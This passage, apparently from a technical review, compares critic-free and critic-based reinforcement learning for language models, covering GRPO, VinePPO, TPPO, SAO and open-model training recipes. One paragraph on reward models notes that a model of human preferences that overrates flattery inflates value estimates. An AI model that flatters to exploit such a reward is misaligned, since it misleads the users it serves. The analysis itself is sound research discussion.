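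The small changes may also reflect how little information RL provides. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit per attempt, which an adapter with millions of parameters can easily store. An auxiliary loss that predicts thousands of tokens of terminal output supplies far more information and might need larger changes. Determining whether RL leaves the representation unchanged requires direct measurements, such as testing how well a simple classifier predicts success from the hidden states before and after training.

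### Finishing a text many times

Like other critic-free methods, GRPO compares a group of responses to the same prompt. It gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes every token of the first and last responses more probable and every token of the other two less probable. If only the first response had succeeded, its advantage would be about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58. The division therefore gives more weight to a rare success, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

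GRPO trains no value network, so a loss meant to improve one has nothing to act on.

Because the reward applies to the whole solution, an excellent step in a failed attempt gets the same −1 as the mistake that made it fail. And if a model solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success to learn from.

Text offers a way to judge individual steps without a critic, because a developer can return to any earlier point by giving the model the unfinished text again. Standard control environments usually allow a reset only to the start of an episode. Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, uses this to estimate the value of an unfinished solution $s_t$ by sampling $K$ continuations $\eta_k$, usually nine, and averaging their rewards:

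$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

If three of nine continuations sampled from before a step succeed, and six of nine sampled from after it succeed, the step gets an advantage of one third. The policy is not trained on the extra continuations.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also compared the predictions of PPO's learned critic with the true value of each unfinished solution, which they estimated from 256 continuations. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65%. VinePPO's estimates were that close 70% to 90% of the time. The critic's accuracy at identifying the best of five possible next steps was near chance for most of training.

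This critic looked well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the final rewards. But it may have mainly learned which problems were easy, which would explain much of the variance without helping it compare two steps in the same solution. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect this is because early steps resemble those in the training data, while later ones are more varied.

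VinePPO's estimates were accurate partly because of the states it evaluated. An estimate from nine pass-or-fail continuations can't fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, since the closest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. For the estimates to be right so often, many unfinished solutions must have been almost certain to succeed or fail.

The better estimates led to better policies on both sets of mathematics problems. VinePPO took longer per update than PPO, but it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the total time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and about two thirds with a 7-billion-parameter model.

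Repeated sampling becomes less attractive as responses get longer. In a software-engineering run described in *PEARL* (2026), generating attempts took 81.8% of the total time, even though it had four times as many GPUs as training did. Each new text also requires its own sampled continuations because, as *SAPO* (2026) notes, methods without a value network cannot generalise values from one state to another.

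### Value networks return

The poor quality of learned critics was a good reason to drop them in 2024. More recent work suggests that much of the problem was how developers trained them.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found the same weakness that Kazemnejad and colleagues did. When predicting whether the next part of a solution would raise or lower the chance of success, a standard critic was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. In one example, the model wrongly stated that an equation had only one solution. The model's true chance of success dropped by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

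Their remedy starts from how a token changes the chance of success. Let $V$ be that chance and $\mathrm{logit}\,V = \log \frac{V}{1-V}$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathrm{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \mathrm{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R = 1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R = 0)}$$

If a token follows in 20% of the cases that end well and 10% of those that end badly, choosing it doubles the odds of success, raising a chance of one half, for example, to two thirds. The 20% is the token's probability under the success-conditioned policy from Russo's work. The calculation relies on transitions being deterministic, so that the token is the only thing that changes between one state and the next.

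TPPO's critic produces one number for each token and adds the numbers up to get the logit. It trains on the same final rewards as before, with a loss suited to probabilities. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was:

| Starting model | PPO | GRPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% |

These gains are large, but the critic was still not good at judging steps. In a test with a fixed policy, it predicted the direction of change with 52.7% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. The more important improvement may have been in the overall level of its estimates. During training, TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. The added structure works without an auxiliary loss, as does *Start Classifying* (2026), which trains critics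 by classification instead of regression.

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between control and language. In over 1,200 training runs, they compared PPO and GRPO on simulated control, mathematics problems and tasks in a Linux terminal. Their explanation is that a critic makes the estimated gradient less noisy but also slightly wrong. If $B$ is the number of attempts per update, the expected cosine similarity between the estimated gradient and the true one is roughly

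$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

where $c$ is the similarity the method would reach with unlimited data and $\nu$ measures its noise. Suppose a critic gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while a group average gives $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 attempts, the similarities are 0.57 for the critic and 0.30 for the group average. At 1,500 attempts they are equal, and at 10,000 they are 0.80 and 0.95.

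In both language and control tasks, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared as the number of attempts per update grew. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but GRPO had caught up by 1,024. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048. In control, the critic helped more on longer tasks. On the simplest one, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at 4 attempts per update when episodes lasted 5 steps, and at 65,536 when they lasted 200.

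This is a serious objection to the idea that text makes value functions unnecessary. GRPO can also replace a critic in simulated control if the batches are large enough, so its success in language may have as much to do with how easy it is to collect many samples as with the nature of text. The comparison gives critics an advantage, though, since Wei and colleagues pretrained their language critics and showed them reference solutions or the tests used for grading. The terminal results also come from only one training run per setting.

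Critics are back in use for training at least one large open model. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method that helped to train the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. SAO makes only one attempt at each task, so the system never has to wait for the slowest attempt in a group. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with SAO solved 97.3% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 93.5% for GRPO with the same stabilising changes. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the figures were 29.8% and 27.0%. When Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with an average of recent rewards for the same prompt, the AIME score fell to 79.8%.

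They got a good critic by pretraining it on much more data, updating it twice for every policy update, and freezing its attention layers. They suggest that pretrained attention already finds the relevant tokens. Freezing it raised the AIME score from 90.6% to 97.3%, but the gain was only 0.3 points on a harder set of problems. This modestly supports the claim that pretraining has supplied the features a critic needs. Pretraining the critic seems to matter more. *Li2SAO* (2026) reproduces the method without this step and finds that GRPO does better on single-turn reasoning, while the critic still does better on agentic tasks.

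So there is again a network that a loss from control could improve. Shan and colleagues mention one 2025 method, VRPO, that puts an information bottleneck in a language model's critic to handle noisy rewards. Latent prediction would be another candidate, but in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), adding it to a control agent's critic was crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

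### What is harder than in control

An Atari game has at most 18 actions, while a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step. RL is feasible with so many choices only because pretraining has already ruled out nearly all of them. As a result, RL rarely tries anything to which the model assigns a low probability, and sampling new continuations of an unfinished text has the same limitation. If the model never samples the right approach, nine continuations will give the text an estimated value of zero, even though a better policy could still have succeeded from that point.

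States also never recur. An agent in a maze can combine what it learns on each visit to the same corner, but a text only gets longer, and two responses that differ in one word never reach the same state afterwards. This removes much of the benefit that BYOL-γ gets in control from learning how states connect. It also makes generalisation more important, because a critic almost never sees the same long text twice, so it is unsurprising that the critic's errors grow late in a solution.

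There are usually many good ways to continue a text, which is one reason predicting an average representation can go wrong. It also complicates contrastive losses, because two correct proofs may have little in common, while a correct proof and a flawed one may differ by a single sign. A loss that groups texts by general similarity would then fail to capture the most important difference, which is whether the proof is correct.

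The reward can also be wrong. The mathematics experiments with VinePPO, TPPO and SAO's critic all used answers that a program could check. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, sampling more continuations gives a more accurate estimate of that model's score, including its mistakes. If the reward model overrates flattery, nine flattering continuations will all score too high, so the estimate will be too high. The reward model's representation therefore matters even if the policy needs no value network. This may be why GRM and InfoRM achieved gains.

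### Tools and conversation

When a model runs commands or talks to a customer, the next state includes a reply that depends on things the text doesn't show, so success can again involve luck. An agent may find the right web page because the search engine happened to rank it first that day, and imitating its query may not work the next day.

Returning to an earlier point also becomes harder. Giving the model the first half of a terminal session restores the text but not the files that later commands deleted. To sample again from any point, a developer would need a copy of the whole machine saved at that point. A developer can restart a customer conversation from its transcript only if the customer is simulated.

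SAO deals with outside replies by leaving them out of the value calculation. If $a_{i,N}$ is the last token of one action and $a_{i+1,0}$ the first token of the next, the critic's temporal-difference error is

$$\delta = r_t + \gamma V(a_{i+1,0}) - V(a_{i,N})$$

The critic never estimates values for the tokens of the tool's reply. This removes only part of the environment's randomness, although Hou and colleagues say that it filters the randomness out. The value at the start of the next action already depends on the reply, so a lucky test result still raises the estimated advantage of the command before it. ECHO and the other next-state losses, by contrast, train the model to predict the replies.

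This may explain why those losses seem more promising than most of the others, since they apply where the model still has something to learn about the environment. However, the results with mismatched observations and random rewards leave other explanations open. An experiment could vary how predictable the same tool's output is and check whether the benefit of a next-state loss changes.

Some features of conversation do not favour a world model. States do not repeat within a single response, but an agent working with tools can return to the same web page or directory. Shan and colleagues note that a method called GiGPO uses these repeated states to compare actions without a critic. Some agents may therefore need neither a learned value function nor extra continuations to judge their individual steps.

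### What open-model developers report

If representation losses were clearly worth using, we might expect to find them in the published recipes of leading open models. Hou and colleagues' account of the RL method behind GLM-5.2 doesn't include one, and neither do the 2025 reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. Kimi K2's developers did add a token loss on selected high-quality text during RL to keep the model from forgetting it, much as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT, but that loss doesn't come from control research.

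Three recipes are a small sample, and the lack of any mention of these losses is weak evidence that they don't work. Developers seldom publish failed attempts, so outsiders can't tell whether a team tried a contrastive loss and dropped it or never tried one. Developers may also keep a successful method secret for commercial reasons, and the account of GLM-5.2 covers only its RL method, not the rest of its post-training. They might also leave out a useful loss because it complicates a large training system, or because more data and longer training were easier ways to get the same gain.

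The same bias makes the published successes look better than they should. A group that tries an auxiliary loss on five tasks and sees a gain on one can publish the result, while a group that sees no gain usually doesn't publish. Correcting this in control took a deliberate comparison against a well-tuned baseline, and language model post-training has not yet had one.
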